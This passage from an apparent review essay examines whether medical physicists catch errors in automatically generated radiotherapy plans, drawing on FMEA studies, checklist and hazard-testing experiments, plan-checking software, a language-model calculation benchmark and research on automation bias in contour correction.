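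All eight centres used software to contour organs, and seven had experience with automatic planning. But their scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.17 for manual review and 0.20 for contouring, so the difference of 0.02 between the two steps means little. The design also made a high score for manual review likely, because any error that gets past the only check in a workflow reaches the patient. A clinic that used the RPA with its QA programme would have more protection.

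### How far the scores support the argument

These analyses were not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. De Kerf and colleagues gave the eight centres a list of failure modes that drew partly on the published analysis by Nealon and colleagues, though the centres could add their own.

A detectability score is a judgement about whether people would notice an error, and nobody in these studies tested it by giving reviewers a plan that contained one. Kisling and colleagues call FMEA "by nature subjective" and report that most of the failure modes they listed never occurred in their 500 or so test cases. The fall in their average from 91 to 68 also came partly from their own assumptions, because they assumed that the QA programme could improve detectability but not worsen it, and they chose the percentage improvements themselves. Court and colleagues did test whether physics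 review catches wrong PTV margins in automatic plans, and they believed theirs was the first experiment to show that it cannot do so reliably.

Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, note that FMEA results may be unreliable because teams overlook failures or lack accurate error rates. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected high-risk failure modes from studies that used different scales and definitions, and warns against using the collected scores for any analysis. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the RPN of 300 for physician review with one from another hospital's manual workflow.

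*Using FMEA to Evaluate the Changes in Patient Risk* (O'Grady, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) scored the risks of manual planning for breast cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and of the hospital's own automated system. Of the 20 failure modes common to both, 18 had a lower risk priority number with automation and 2 were unchanged. Automation added 9 new failure modes, all of which the team considered low risk. The hospital was assessing software it had built. It also added extra checks to the software during the analysis, so some of the improvement may have come from those checks.

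Even a fair comparison of RPNs could hide a drop in the detection rate. In manual planning, an error with a severity of 8 might be fairly common and fairly easy to catch, scoring 6 for occurrence and 4 for detectability, which gives an RPN of 192. With automation, the same error might become rare but hard to catch, scoring 2 and 8. The RPN would fall by a third, to 128, although reviewers would miss the error more often when it occurred. O'Grady and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a lower detection rate. An FMEA would support the pessimistic view only if the same errors had worse detectability scores in the automatic workflow, and even those scores would be opinions.

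Kisling and colleagues concluded that the risks remaining after the QA programme were similar to those of manual planning. They noted that other groups had already identified failure of the physician's review as a risk without automation. Their highest-scoring failure was a misplaced isocentre, which had a poor detectability score of 8 before the QA programme. But physicists reviewing the mock charts, which did not involve automatic planning, also missed an isocentre wrongly located in the planning system more often than they found it.

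## Why automatic plans might be as easy to check, or easier

The MD Anderson researchers who warned that automation could hide errors also built the RPA, and their papers contain many of the arguments that automatic plans might be as easy to check as manual ones, or easier. Software plans every patient in the same way, so a departure from the pattern might be easy to notice. It can also produce a report designed for the checker and transfer numbers without anyone retyping them. Its consistent output is also easier for other software to check. All of this could reduce the number of errors that reach patients, but it would not necessarily help a physicist catch a larger share of the errors in the plans she checks.

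### Uniform plans

Some human planners habitually make particular errors. At the clinic where Semeniuk and Wroe tested their chart-checking program, the share of plans with at least one error ranged from about 22% to 62% between dosimetrists. This variation was far greater than chance would produce (p ≈ 0.00002) and was unrelated to experience. One dosimetrist made mistakes in the imaging schedule in 49% of plans, another in 2%. Two others kept misnaming part of the plan, apparently because they had misunderstood the department's naming convention.

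A physicist who checks her colleagues' manual plans has to allow for each planner's habits, and may mistake an error for a habit. Planning software has only one way of doing things, so a run of 50 sound plans would teach her what a sound plan looks like, though it might also make her complacent. Some settings in automatic plans have only one right value. Kisling and colleagues give the example of the collimator, the device that shapes the beam, whose angle should always be 0 in the RPA's four-beam plans. Any other angle is a mistake, whereas in a manual plan the planner might have chosen it.

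Some automatic plans are indistinguishable from manual ones. *Integration of automation into an existing clinical workflow* (2020) describes software for planning total body irradiation, which treats the whole body at once. The developers replanned 25 earlier patients and confirmed that the software's output is exactly equivalent to a manual plan. An error in such a plan should be as easy to see as in a manual one, unless the checker looks less carefully because she knows software made it.

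Nobody seems to have tested whether people spot oddities more easily in uniform plans, and Kisling and colleagues do not claim that they do. Uniformity is also of little use to checkers who cannot tell which deviations matter. Kisling and colleagues report that earlier work with the RPA showed non-specialists were unlikely to identify badly shaped beams reliably, even with examples of correct ones for reference.

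Checkers may also dislike the pattern itself. In a 2024 study by Court and colleagues, four oncologists scored the RPA's lymph node contours for head and neck cancer. Three found 72% to 100% of the contours usable with at most minor edits, but the fourth found only 12% usable. Almost every plan would look wrong to that oncologist, so looking wrong would not help them identify the plans that contained an error.

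Uniformity also doesn't help checkers find a mistake that the software makes every time. If somebody sets the wrong default margin when a clinic installs the system, every plan will have that margin and none will look unusual. A physicist would have to compare the margin with the clinic's written protocol to find the mistake. If a planner used the wrong margin in a manual plan, it would at least differ from her colleagues' plans.

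### Fewer numbers to copy

*Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (2018) cites an estimate that there are about 270 steps between a patient's first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning. Information passes through many programs during these steps, and people often transfer it between programs by hand. Semeniuk and Wroe's program found many mistakes in these transfers. Among the errors in instructions for shifting the patient from the skin marks to the isocentre, 64% were incomplete instructions and 36% were wrong distances or directions.

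Kisling and colleagues expect automation to prevent many copying errors between the prescription form and the planning system, and to reduce handoffs between staff. Automation can also enforce the order of steps. In just over half of the prescription errors that Semeniuk and Wroe found, a planner had sent the plan for physics review before the physician approved the prescription. The RPA does not start planning until somebody has approved the service request. However, it cannot check whether the prescription on that form is the one the physician wanted, so the prescription must still be entered correctly.

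Automation could lower the detection rate by preventing errors that checkers catch easily, even though fewer errors would be good for patients. Copying errors tend to leave two different numbers in the chart, and in the mock charts physicists caught 12 of 13 mismatches between planned and prescribed dose but none of the six wrong scans. Suppose a clinic's manual plans contain 10 dose mismatches, of which physicists catch 9, and 10 wrong scans, of which they catch 1. Their detection rate is 50%. If automation prevents all the mismatches and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 10%, although the number of missed errors falls from 10 to 9.

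### A report designed for checking

With each plan, the RPA produces a PDF report that guides the reviewer through the settings to check. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* reports that the RPA's developers also tested and revised its user interface before release, partly through hazard testing, in which users carry out realistic tasks that contain deliberately planted errors. If good documentation makes errors easier to find, the report should help physicists find them.

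Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this. Eight MD Anderson physicists, each with at least two years' clinical experience, reviewed 10 RPA plans with their reports: four for cervical cancer, three for the chest wall and three for head and neck cancer. Five of the plans contained a seeded error that the group's earlier FMEA had classed as high risk:

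- treatment of the wrong side of the body
- an isocentre that the software had failed to identify
- coverage of the CTV that did not match the prescription
- a wrong dose normalisation, the step that scales the whole dose distribution up or down to the intended level
- a misplaced reference point, which is the point the planning system uses to record dose

The physicists first reviewed plans in their usual way. After a two-week break, they reviewed 10 different plans with a similar mix of errors, using a 90-item checklist that Nealon and colleagues had compiled from TG-275, the AAPM practice guideline and the FMEA. The physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it (p = 0.02).

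In a survey afterwards, 80% said the checklist was too long, and many of its items repeated what they already did in any plan review. The researchers cut it to 18 items, keeping the ones aimed at failures of automatic planning, and tried it on 14 medical physics residents (physicists in supervised clinical training). Each resident reviewed 10 plans, 5 of them with errors. The eight without a checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%) and the six with one found 21 of 30 (70%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

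Detection varied a good deal between types of error. The counts below follow from the published percentages, assuming each person saw one error of each type per round.

| Seeded error | Physicists, no checklist | Physicists, checklist | Residents, no checklist | Residents, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose normalisation | 25% (2 of 8) | 75% (6 of 8) | Not reported | Not reported |
| CTV coverage does not match prescription | 50% (4 of 8) | 100% (8 of 8) | 0% (0 of 8) | 17% (1 of 6) |
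| Unidentified isocentre; misplaced reference point | Highest rates, no figures | Highest rates, no figures | Highest rates, no figures | Highest rates, no figures |
| All five errors | 68% (27 of 40) | 88% (35 of 40) | 53% (21 of 40) | 70% (21 of 30) |

Nealon and colleagues describe two types of error, isocentre and reference point errors, as somewhat particular to the RPA. People found these more often than any others, with or without a checklist, which the researchers attribute to the clarity of the plan report. This is the best evidence for the favourable view, because it suggests that an error peculiar to automation need not be hard to see if the software displays the relevant information well. In the mock charts, by contrast, physicists found an isocentre wrongly located in the planning system only 38% of the time. The two isocentre errors differ, though, because an isocentre that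 the software failed to find may leave an obvious gap in the report, while a misplaced one still has a full set of plausible coordinates.

The physicists' entire gain from the checklist came from errors in dose normalisation and CTV coverage, the first two rows of the table. They found 6 of these 16 errors without the checklist and 14 with it. They found 21 of the other 24 errors both with and without it. Normalisation and coverage errors can also occur in manual plans, so a checklist might help just as much there. Without the checklist, the physicists found only 25% of the normalisation errors, whereas physicists reviewing the mock charts caught 92% of dose mismatches. This counts against the view that automatic plans are as easy to check as manual ones, though a wrong normalisation may be harder to notice because the prescription itself can still be correct.

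### What the checklist study can support

Nobody in this study reviewed a manual plan, so its results can only be compared with those of other studies. Nealon and colleagues compare their checklist results, 88% and 70%, with the 67% from the mock charts and the 63% from the 2012 incident study, and take the higher figures as a sign that errors in RPA plans are evident. But the physicists in the mock-chart experiment had no RPA checklist, and the 63% is not a detection rate. It is fairer to compare the 67% from the mock charts with the 68% (27 of 40) found without the checklist. These rates are almost the same, although 27 of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 80%.

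The benefit of the checklist is uncertain. In the first study, all the physicists used it in the second round, after they had reviewed 10 RPA plans and got used to the reports. The researchers acknowledge that practice could have produced some of the improvement. A slightly easier second set of plans could have done so too. The researchers did wait until both rounds were over before telling the physicists which errors they had missed.

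In the second study, Nealon and colleagues assigned the residents at random, which removes the problem of order, but some of those given the checklist dropped out. If the less conscientious ones left, the six who remained would have done better than the other group even without a checklist. The paper also gives a mean of 2.9 errors found per resident without the checklist, but 21 errors among eight residents is 2.6 each. A two-sided t-test using the published standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.08 for a mean of 2.6 and about 0.21 for 2.9, so the 2.9 is probably the mistake.

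Nealon and colleagues do not report how often checkers raised false alarms in either study. A 90-item list might lead people to flag more plans, including correct ones. Half of the plans contained an error, so indiscriminate flagging would often have been right.

Training videos described possible errors and how to find them in the report, but only 60% of the participants in the first study and 29% of the residents went through all the material. Nealon and colleagues expect that detection would have been better if more participants had finished it. That may be so, but clinic staff are unlikely to complete much more of the training than study volunteers did, so the results with incomplete training may be more realistic. The researchers planned to deal with incomplete training by giving new users test plans with seeded errors, and letting them start planning with the RPA only once they had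 found every error.

The report also helps only if people open it. In the 2026 test of prescription and margin errors, Court and colleagues withheld the service request because they assumed that a reviewer in a busy clinic might look only at the plan. They also added the warning "NonStandardMargin" to the name of the structure, where a reviewer could hardly avoid seeing it, but this did not improve the detection of wrong margins.

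### Software that checks plans

Checking software goes through its whole list every time, however many sound plans came before. Clinics have used it for more than a decade, and there is much more evidence about it than about human checkers of automatic plans. Most of that evidence compares a clinic before and after it introduced a tool:

- Covington, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*, describe a tool at the University of Michigan that automated 19 of the 33 items on the clinic's checklist.
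- Berry, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and safety increases*, evaluated an expanded version of the Michigan tool at Memorial Sloan Kettering.
- Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020), in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document*, followed six years of reported errors at the Cleveland Clinic, which combined a checking program with standard reports and checklists.
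- *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* (2019) compares 10 plans checked with a tool and 10 checked by hand.
- Wahlstedt and Jensen (2021), in *Automation of DVH constraint checks and physics quality control review*, ran a program on plans that people had already reviewed, as Semeniuk and Wroe did in 2026.

| Study | Plans | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Covington and colleagues | Routine clinical plans | 60% fewer patient delays in the six months after release |
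| *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* | 20 clinical plans | 5 errors in 10 plans checked by hand, 1 in 10 checked with the tool; mean check 21.7 and 11.1 minutes |
| Berry and colleagues | Made by human planners | Issues found by checkers fell from 200 in 187 checks to 127 in 186; mean check fell from 49.4 to 39.3 minutes |
| Xia and colleagues (2020) | Made by human planners | Reported errors fell from 3.4% to 1.5% of plans; serious errors and near misses from 0.6% to 0.1% |
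| Wahlstedt and Jensen | 331 consecutive approved plans | 433 of 12,783 automated checks failed |
| Semeniuk and Wroe | Made by human planners | At least one error in 37% of 159 approved plans |

Human planners made the plans in three of these studies. The others used routine clinical plans from 2021 or earlier, and people probably made most of those too. The table therefore shows that checking software helps with manual plans. It would presumably also help with automatic plans, but that would not make them easier to check than manual ones.

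At Memorial Sloan Kettering, planners ran such a tool themselves and fixed what it flagged before they sent the plan to a physicist. Physicists then found fewer issues of the kinds the tool covered, 13 instead of 50, because fewer reached them. The tool had plainly warned of six of those 13, but planners had not acted on the warnings. Total issues fell by 36.5%, from 200 to 127, which Berry and colleagues report as a 64% reduction, apparently because 127 is 64% of 200. But issues the tool did not check for also fell, from 150 to 114, and they suggest that other safety work in the department contributed.

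We can't tell from these results what share of errors the physicists caught. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, they found fewer issues after the tool was introduced. According to the Cleveland study by Xia and colleagues, physicists in Michigan kept finding about as many because the tool made errors more visible. Both clinics considered the tool a success.

Wahlstedt and Jensen provide clearer evidence that software catches problems people miss, because human reviewers had already passed all 331 plans in their study. Most of the 433 failed checks were minor. Nineteen had affected or could have affected the dose to the target, and three could have put a precisely aimed brain treatment in the wrong place, which is worrying for a clinic that relies on manual review.

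Checking software finds only the problems someone has programmed it to look for. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the tool could have identified a quarter of the issues that physicists were finding before it was introduced. At the Cleveland Clinic, reported errors rose from 18 in 2016 to 46 in 2017, when the hospital replaced five of its six treatment machines. They fell to 33 the following year, after staff wrote new checks for the new equipment. Semeniuk and Wroe's program runs in about ten seconds, but a person still has to decide whether the contours are good enough and whether the plan treats the intended target on the correct side.

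### Checks built for automatic plans

Software should be able to check automatic plans more easily because they are more uniform, which allows tighter limits. In statistical process control, a program tracks a measurement from plan to plan, such as beam size, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside the usual range. If seven dosimetrists each have their own style, the usual range is wide and can include errors. Plans made by one piece of software have a narrower range, so smaller errors will fall outside it. *Statistical process control to monitor use of a web‐based autoplanning tool* (2022) covers this kind of monitoring for the RPA.

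The RPA's QA programme repeats some steps, such as drawing the organs, with a second method. Court and colleagues (2024) reason that two independent methods are unlikely to fail in the same way, so a disagreement between them suggests an error in one. Another check confirms that the scan shows the right part of the body by matching it to a full-body scan. In Kisling and colleagues' analysis, 79 of the 113 possible causes of failure had at least one such check or a prompted manual check. The median detectability score improved from 5 to 3, but this was the team's own estimate.

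The second method can be worse than the one it checks. In the 2024 study, oncologists judged 85% of the RPA's main rectum contours usable without changes, but only 40% of the checking algorithm's. When the two methods disagree, the plan may well be fine, and a physicist who investigates several false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

The system has no second algorithm for target contours. Court and colleagues explain that differences between these contours probably reflect treatment philosophy more than error. That is reasonable, since two good oncologists may draw different targets, but it means people must find target errors without that check. The residents in the checklist study did this badly, and only one of the 14 noticed that CTV coverage did not match the prescription. The physicists did better, which suggests that experience matters more here than the software's design.

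### Language models as checkers

Language models might one day take on some of the checks that need judgement. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 of them on medical physics calculations, such as how many monitor units (the units of a treatment machine's output) a beam should deliver. In the checking tasks, each model received either a colleague's full worksheet or only the final result, and had to mark it correct or incorrect. Half of these items contained one deliberately inserted error.

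Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors with at most 4% false alarms in both formats. Others did much worse; Mistral Large 3, for example, flagged 67% of the correct worksheets. Most of the errors were large (85% changed the final result by at least 5%), and a simple rule that flagged unusual results without doing any calculation caught 37% of them.

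The results apply to only one part of a physics review, the independent check of a calculation, which conventional software already does well. The models did not check any treatment plans, automatic or manual. They received no scan, contours or dose distribution, and the data they did receive were always correct, so the test could not include a wrong scan or a mistyped prescription. No physicist has done the same tasks for comparison.

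False alarms would also matter more in a clinic than in the test, because real errors are much rarer there. Claude Opus 5.5, shown only the result, caught 99% of errors and flagged 4% of correct results. If it checked 10,000 calculations of which 100 were wrong, it would flag 99 of the wrong ones and about 396 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only one alarm in five would be real. For the seven weaker models, Nusrat puts the share of real alarms at 9% or less.

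A follow-up test examined one error, a missing correction for distance. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so a calculation needs this correction if the clinic measures the beam at one distance and treats at another. In Nusrat's 20 cases, leaving it out raised the output by 3.0% to 6.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 made the correction in all 20 of its own calculations and identified the omission in all 20 worksheets, but when given only the results, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out of all its own calculations, accepted all 20 wrong results and flagged 19 of the 20 correct ones. If a clinic used such a model both to calculate the dose and to check it, the check would match the wrong calculation.

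## Whether checkers do less when software has done the planning

Clear reports and uniform plans are of little use if people check automatic plans less thoroughly. A physicist reviewing the plan for the man with prostate cancer might spend ten minutes on it instead of thirty. She might take her usual time but check fewer items. Or she might do everything she considers her job, while nobody has taken over a check that the planner used to do. In that last case, telling her to slow down or be more careful would not get the missing check done.

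Some of the reduction in checking is deliberate. De Kerf and colleagues point out that clinics still check by hand after each automated task, and that full automation would save more time by removing these intermediate checks. Their hypothetical workflow kept only the final review. A clinic that adopted it would do less checking overall, even if the final reviewers were as thorough as before.

### Time spent on each plan

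No published study appears to have timed the same reviewers on automatic and manual plans, or recorded which items they checked in each. The only review times for automatic plans are the reviewers' own estimates. In the checklist experiment reported in *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), 83% of participants said they took less than 30 minutes per plan. Checks of manual plans averaged 49.4 minutes at Memorial Sloan Kettering before it introduced its checking tool and 21.7 minutes in the 2019 comparison, so 30 minutes could be quick or slow depending on the clinic.

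The estimates may also be unreliable. Everyone who answered the survey said the checklist had not changed how long their reviews took, though most of the physicists had found it too long. The overlap between the list and their usual checks could explain this, but they may also not have kept close track of the time.

The residents reported spending less time on each plan than the experienced physicists did, and they found fewer errors. Nealon and colleagues suggest that less thorough reviews could explain the difference, but so could inexperience. Checking software can also take over some of the work, so a short review may still be a careful one.

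Two groups of researchers had the plans they needed to measure review time properly, but they compared how long the plans took to make instead. *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for total marrow lymphoid irradiation* describes a test in which four physicians and a physicist compared automatic and manual plans for the same ten patients. *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for VMAT craniospinal irradiation (VMAT-CSI)* describes one in which two physicians and a physicist judged 40 plans, half of them automatic. Both groups hid which plans were automatic. That is the right way to compare quality, but it means neither test could show whether physicists relax when they know software made the plan.

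### Items checked

The best evidence on skipped items comes from the prostate experiment by Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. Two of the five physicists did not comment on the PTV margin in any of the 20 plans, so they missed every wrong one. One of the two began to flag margins in a later round, after somebody had drawn attention to the problem, so that physicist could evidently check margins but had not been doing so.

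Three of the five reviewers checked margins, which Court and colleagues point out is in line with the share in the TG-275 survey of ordinary practice in 2016. The reviewers did not hurry through the plans either. They commented on the quality of contours, unmet dose limits, a hip implant whose density nobody had corrected and the spacing of the grid used to calculate dose. The experiment therefore gives no sign that physicists check margins less often in automatic plans, as critics who warn of complacency would predict, although five people from one hospital could not have revealed a moderate difference.

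The checks physicists perform also vary with circumstances unrelated to who made the plan. Schofield and colleagues used the 2016 survey to compare physicists who said that staff could always discuss errors openly with those who said this was less often true. Of the 22 high-risk checks that varied between types of clinic, 19 also varied with this answer, and physicists who answered "always" were the most likely to perform them. The analysis considered one factor at a time, so other differences between the clinics may explain the pattern.

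Physicists also checked contours more consistently when their records and planning software shared a database than when they had to move data between separate systems. Schofield and colleagues suggest that verifying these transfers may take up time that physicists would otherwise spend on contours. The RPA is separate from the clinic's own planning system, so staff have to move contours and plans between the two. If Schofield and colleagues are right, automatic planning with the RPA could reduce contour checking even if no one becomes complacent. A planning tool built into the clinic's existing system would not require these transfers.

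### Hazard tests at three approval steps

Before the RPA computes a plan, people have to approve the service request, the CT scan and, if staff have edited them, the contours. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would notice errors at each step. The researchers chose errors from their earlier FMEA that had happened before, would at least affect the dose and could be simulated.

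Each participant joined a video call with a member of the RPA team, watched a training video, then worked through a set of patients while voicing any concerns. The researchers said they were evaluating the system's usability and did not mention that the data might contain errors. This makes the test more realistic than one in which people know they are looking for mistakes. But the participants had just watched a video about what to look at, and somebody was observing them, so they may have been more attentive than in routine work.

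| Step | Reviewers | Seeded errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service request, original form | 4 radiation oncology residents, 10 requests each | Wrong lymph nodes selected; wrong prescription | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Service request, redesigned form | 5 new residents, same 10 patients | Same two | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists, 15 scans each | Part of the body cut off; field border in the wrong place; wrong isocentre | 13 of 15 (87%) |
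| Contours, first attempt | 1 physicist, 10 patients | Slices missing from a target; one side of a target missing | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Contours, after restart | Apparently 3 physicists, 5 patients each | Slices missing from a target | 0 of 3 (0%) |

At the first step, four residents compared each service request with a PDF of the patient's prescription. All four caught the wrong dose, but two missed the wrong lymph nodes. For head and neck cancer, the form has to specify which nodes to treat for three targets, and the original version packed these into a dense list. The residents said mistakes there were easy to overlook and suggested separating the left side of the neck from the right. After the researchers redesigned the form this way, five new residents caught both errors.

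The improvement is plausible, but the numbers are very small. If two of the nine residents were going to fail to notice the wrong nodes whichever form they used, chance alone would have put both in the first group of four about one time in six. Nealon and colleagues planned to collect more feedback before using the form in clinics.

The therapists had to answer six yes-or-no questions about each scan, such as whether the software had identified the isocentre correctly and whether the scan covered enough of the body. Four of the five caught all three errors. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the risk to the patient, but was distracted by something in the surroundings and approved all the scans anyway.

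How to score that therapist is debatable. In their table, Nealon and colleagues give the therapist credit for one of three errors, which brings the average to 87%. Their abstract gives 83%, which is probably a mistake, since no whole number of errors out of 15 gives that figure. The therapists noticed all 15 errors but stopped the scan from going forward for only 12 of them, or 80%. The second count matters more to the patient, since an error that someone notices and then approves still goes into the plan.

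Results were much worse at the contour step, when the physician or dosimetrist has already corrected the software's contours and somebody uploads the edited file to the RPA. Nealon and colleagues expected physicists to do this job, because the errors likely to arise during an upload are data transfer failures. The researchers deleted ten slices from the target contour of one patient with cervical cancer, which left gaps, and removed one side of a target in another patient.

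The first physicist found one of the two errors. That session also revealed a bug that made the software report that nobody had edited the contours, although several slices were missing. The physicist said that physicists would be unlikely to check a target's accuracy at this stage, since that was the physician's task. The researchers stopped the test, fixed the bug and dropped the patient with the one-sided target. Because time was short, they restarted with five patients instead of ten. The missing slices were now the only error, and none of the physicists noticed it.

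According to the abstract, physicists detected none of the errors, but this leaves out the first physicist's catch. Only three people were in the restarted test, so a true detection rate as high as 56% would still be compatible with three misses. The result is still worrying, because anyone who scrolled through the slices could have seen the gaps, and the fixed software should have displayed a warning that someone had made large edits to the contour.

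### Checks that belong to nobody

Nealon and colleagues asked the physicists what had gone wrong. The physicists had to find and upload the right file, match each contour's name to the one the RPA uses, and then confirm that the contours looked reasonable. Many saw this last step as a button they had to press to get the plan made. They also disliked reading contours in a long PDF, where mistakes were easier to overlook than in their usual planning system.

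Several physicists also said that contouring and planning were not among their clinical duties. They were uncomfortable questioning the physician's judgement or the RPA's output, which could lead them to accept wrong output even after checking it properly. The AAPM guideline by Xia and colleagues gives some support to their view of their duties. Under it, the physician approves all contours and the planner checks that they are reasonable, while the physicist's list has no item on their shape. The RPA's workflow had no planner at this point and gave the planner's check to the physicist, whose professional guideline did not include it.

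The researchers concluded that clinics should not rely on this step to catch contouring errors, and that the radiation oncologist must review the contours thoroughly before approving the final plan. They proposed stressing this in training, though users often don't read training material.

Physicians may not be a reliable safeguard. Turchan, Arya and colleagues surveyed physicists and dosimetrists in February 2019 about who reviews organ contours (*Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, 2020). Only 19% said their clinic had a formal process for physicians to review them. Among respondents at clinics without one, 20% said physicians rarely or never reviewed the contours, compared with none at clinics with a formal process.

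Respondents at clinics with a formal process were also more likely to report that staff found serious contouring errors before treatment (35%, versus 16% elsewhere). That fits the idea that making somebody responsible helps catch errors, but the survey could not show how many errors there were to find.

Only about 4% of the people on the two mailing lists responded, and they described their physicians' habits rather than their own. The survey's questions about review also concerned organs, whereas the hazard test removed slices from a target. Physicians usually draw targets themselves and may check them more carefully.

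Of the respondents who drew organ contours, 67% rarely or never used software to help, so doubt about who reviews contours was common before automation reached many of these clinics. Automation makes that doubt more serious, because in a manual workflow a dosimetrist who drew the bladder has at least looked at every slice of it. If software draws the bladder and the physician assumes that the physicist will check it, perhaps nobody will.

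### Automation or poor task design?

The hazard tests had no manual arm, so they cannot show that the physicists would have done better with the same contours in a manual workflow. Most of the seeded errors were also human ones, such as choosing the wrong nodes, typing the wrong dose or uploading damaged files. The physicists who missed the gaps had overlooked damage that the researchers attributed to human error, not a bad contour from the RPA.

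Much of the evidence suggests that checkers miss errors because of how their task is designed. The residents improved when the researchers rearranged a form, with no change in how much of the planning was automatic. The therapists, who had a short list of direct questions, mostly caught a wrong isocentre even though the software had placed it. The physicists had to answer a vague question at the end of a clerical task, in an unfamiliar format, about something they considered another profession's responsibility. If a hospital organised a manual workflow that way, its physicists would probably miss gaps in contours too. The comparison is loose, though, because the three groups also differed in profession and in the errors they had to find.

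Still, automation was partly responsible for the badly designed task. The upload step exists because the contours have to leave the RPA for editing and then come back. The RPA's designers also needed somebody to approve the contours, because no planner would work with them afterwards. In a manual workflow, a planner would probably notice a target with ten missing slices while trying to cover it with dose. A clinic could restore much of that protection by having a dosimetrist open the edited contours in the planning system before the upload, though this would use up some of the time that automation saves.

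## Whether checkers defer to what the software produced

A physician can check every slice of a contour, notice that it looks odd near the bladder, and still approve it because he trusts the software. Clearer forms and duties would not prevent this, because he did the check and then overruled his own judgment. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the software's wrong one in 6% of cases.

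Automation bias is usually harder to identify, because nobody knows what the person would have decided alone. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, divide the mistakes it causes into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. Omission errors are easily confused with inattention. If a physicist approves a plan with a misplaced isocentre, her approval alone doesn't show whether she trusted the software or wasn't paying attention.

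Anchoring can occur even when the checker is paying attention and disagrees with the software. Suppose the software's prostate contour extends 10 mm into the bladder, and the physician pulls it back by only 3 mm. Most of the error remains because he started from the software's contour. The same could happen with a colleague's contour, so anchoring doesn't require any special trust in machines.

### Physicians correcting contours

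The closest radiotherapy evidence is a study of bladder cancer treatment in Essen, Germany, *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026). In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at the start of a session and adapt the plan to the patient's anatomy that day. Software carries the target contour over from an earlier scan, and a physician corrects it.

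Thirteen physicians corrected contours from 10 treatment sessions, with the earlier scan and its contour shown alongside. They worked through all 10 cases three times within three months. Each time, a case's starting contour came from a different method, and the physicians did not know which one. Two of the methods reshaped the earlier contour to fit the new scan, and the third copied it onto the new scan.

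The researchers measured 13 short stretches of contour where the two reshaping methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each stretch lay near a landmark, such as the edge of a bone, so they could work out where the contour should have run. They then compared each physician's two corrected versions of the same stretch. The version that started out worse was still worse after correction in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 94%).

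That figure makes the corrections look worse than they were. A physician who reduced a 10 mm error to 2 mm and a 3 mm error to 1 mm would have done good work but still added to the 151. The size of the remaining error is more informative. On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction, so a stretch that began 10 mm out of place ended about 7 mm out. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all of it.

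Inattention does not fully explain this, because the physicians made the larger adjustment to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 comparisons. They mostly saw which contour needed more work but did not move it far enough, as anchoring would predict. Combining all the physicians' corrections into a consensus contour hardly helped, leaving about 62% of the error. A second reviewer who starts from the same contour may therefore make much the same mistake as the first.

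Guberina and colleagues compared better and worse starting contours and found that the final contour depends heavily on the starting one. They call this effect automation bias, but nobody in the study drew the target from scratch or corrected a contour that they believed a colleague had drawn. The study therefore cannot show that physicians would have corrected a colleague's contour more fully.

The physicians seem to have removed a similar share of small and large errors. Over the rest of the contour, where the two reshaping methods typically differed by only 1.8 mm, about 75% of the difference remained after correction. If the physicians had left errors alone because they considered them harmless, they should have tolerated the small ones and corrected the large ones.

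Some of the remaining errors would have affected treatment. With a 3 mm PTV margin, tissue would have received too little dose in 38% of the selected stretches before correction and in 23% afterwards. With a 7 mm margin, the figure after correction was 8%. Clinics often use margins of 7 to 15 mm above the bladder, which would compensate for most of these errors, but one purpose of adaptive treatment is to reduce margins.

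*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared editing software-drawn contours with drawing them from scratch. Two oncologists, each with over 10 years' experience, first outlined the prostate by hand, then two months later edited contours that commercial software had drawn for the same patients. A panel of three specialists agreed on reference contours. The table gives the results for the CTV in 25 patients. Overlap runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and edge distance is roughly the largest gap between the two outlines, ignoring the most extreme 5%.

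| CTV contour compared with the reference | Overlap, first oncologist | Overlap, second oncologist | Edge distance, first oncologist | Edge distance, second oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 | 9.7 mm | 9.7 mm |
| Software, edited by the oncologist | 0.81 | 0.80 | 8.3 mm | 11.8 mm |
| Drawn from scratch by the oncologist | 0.85 | 0.83 | 5.8 mm | 5.4 mm |

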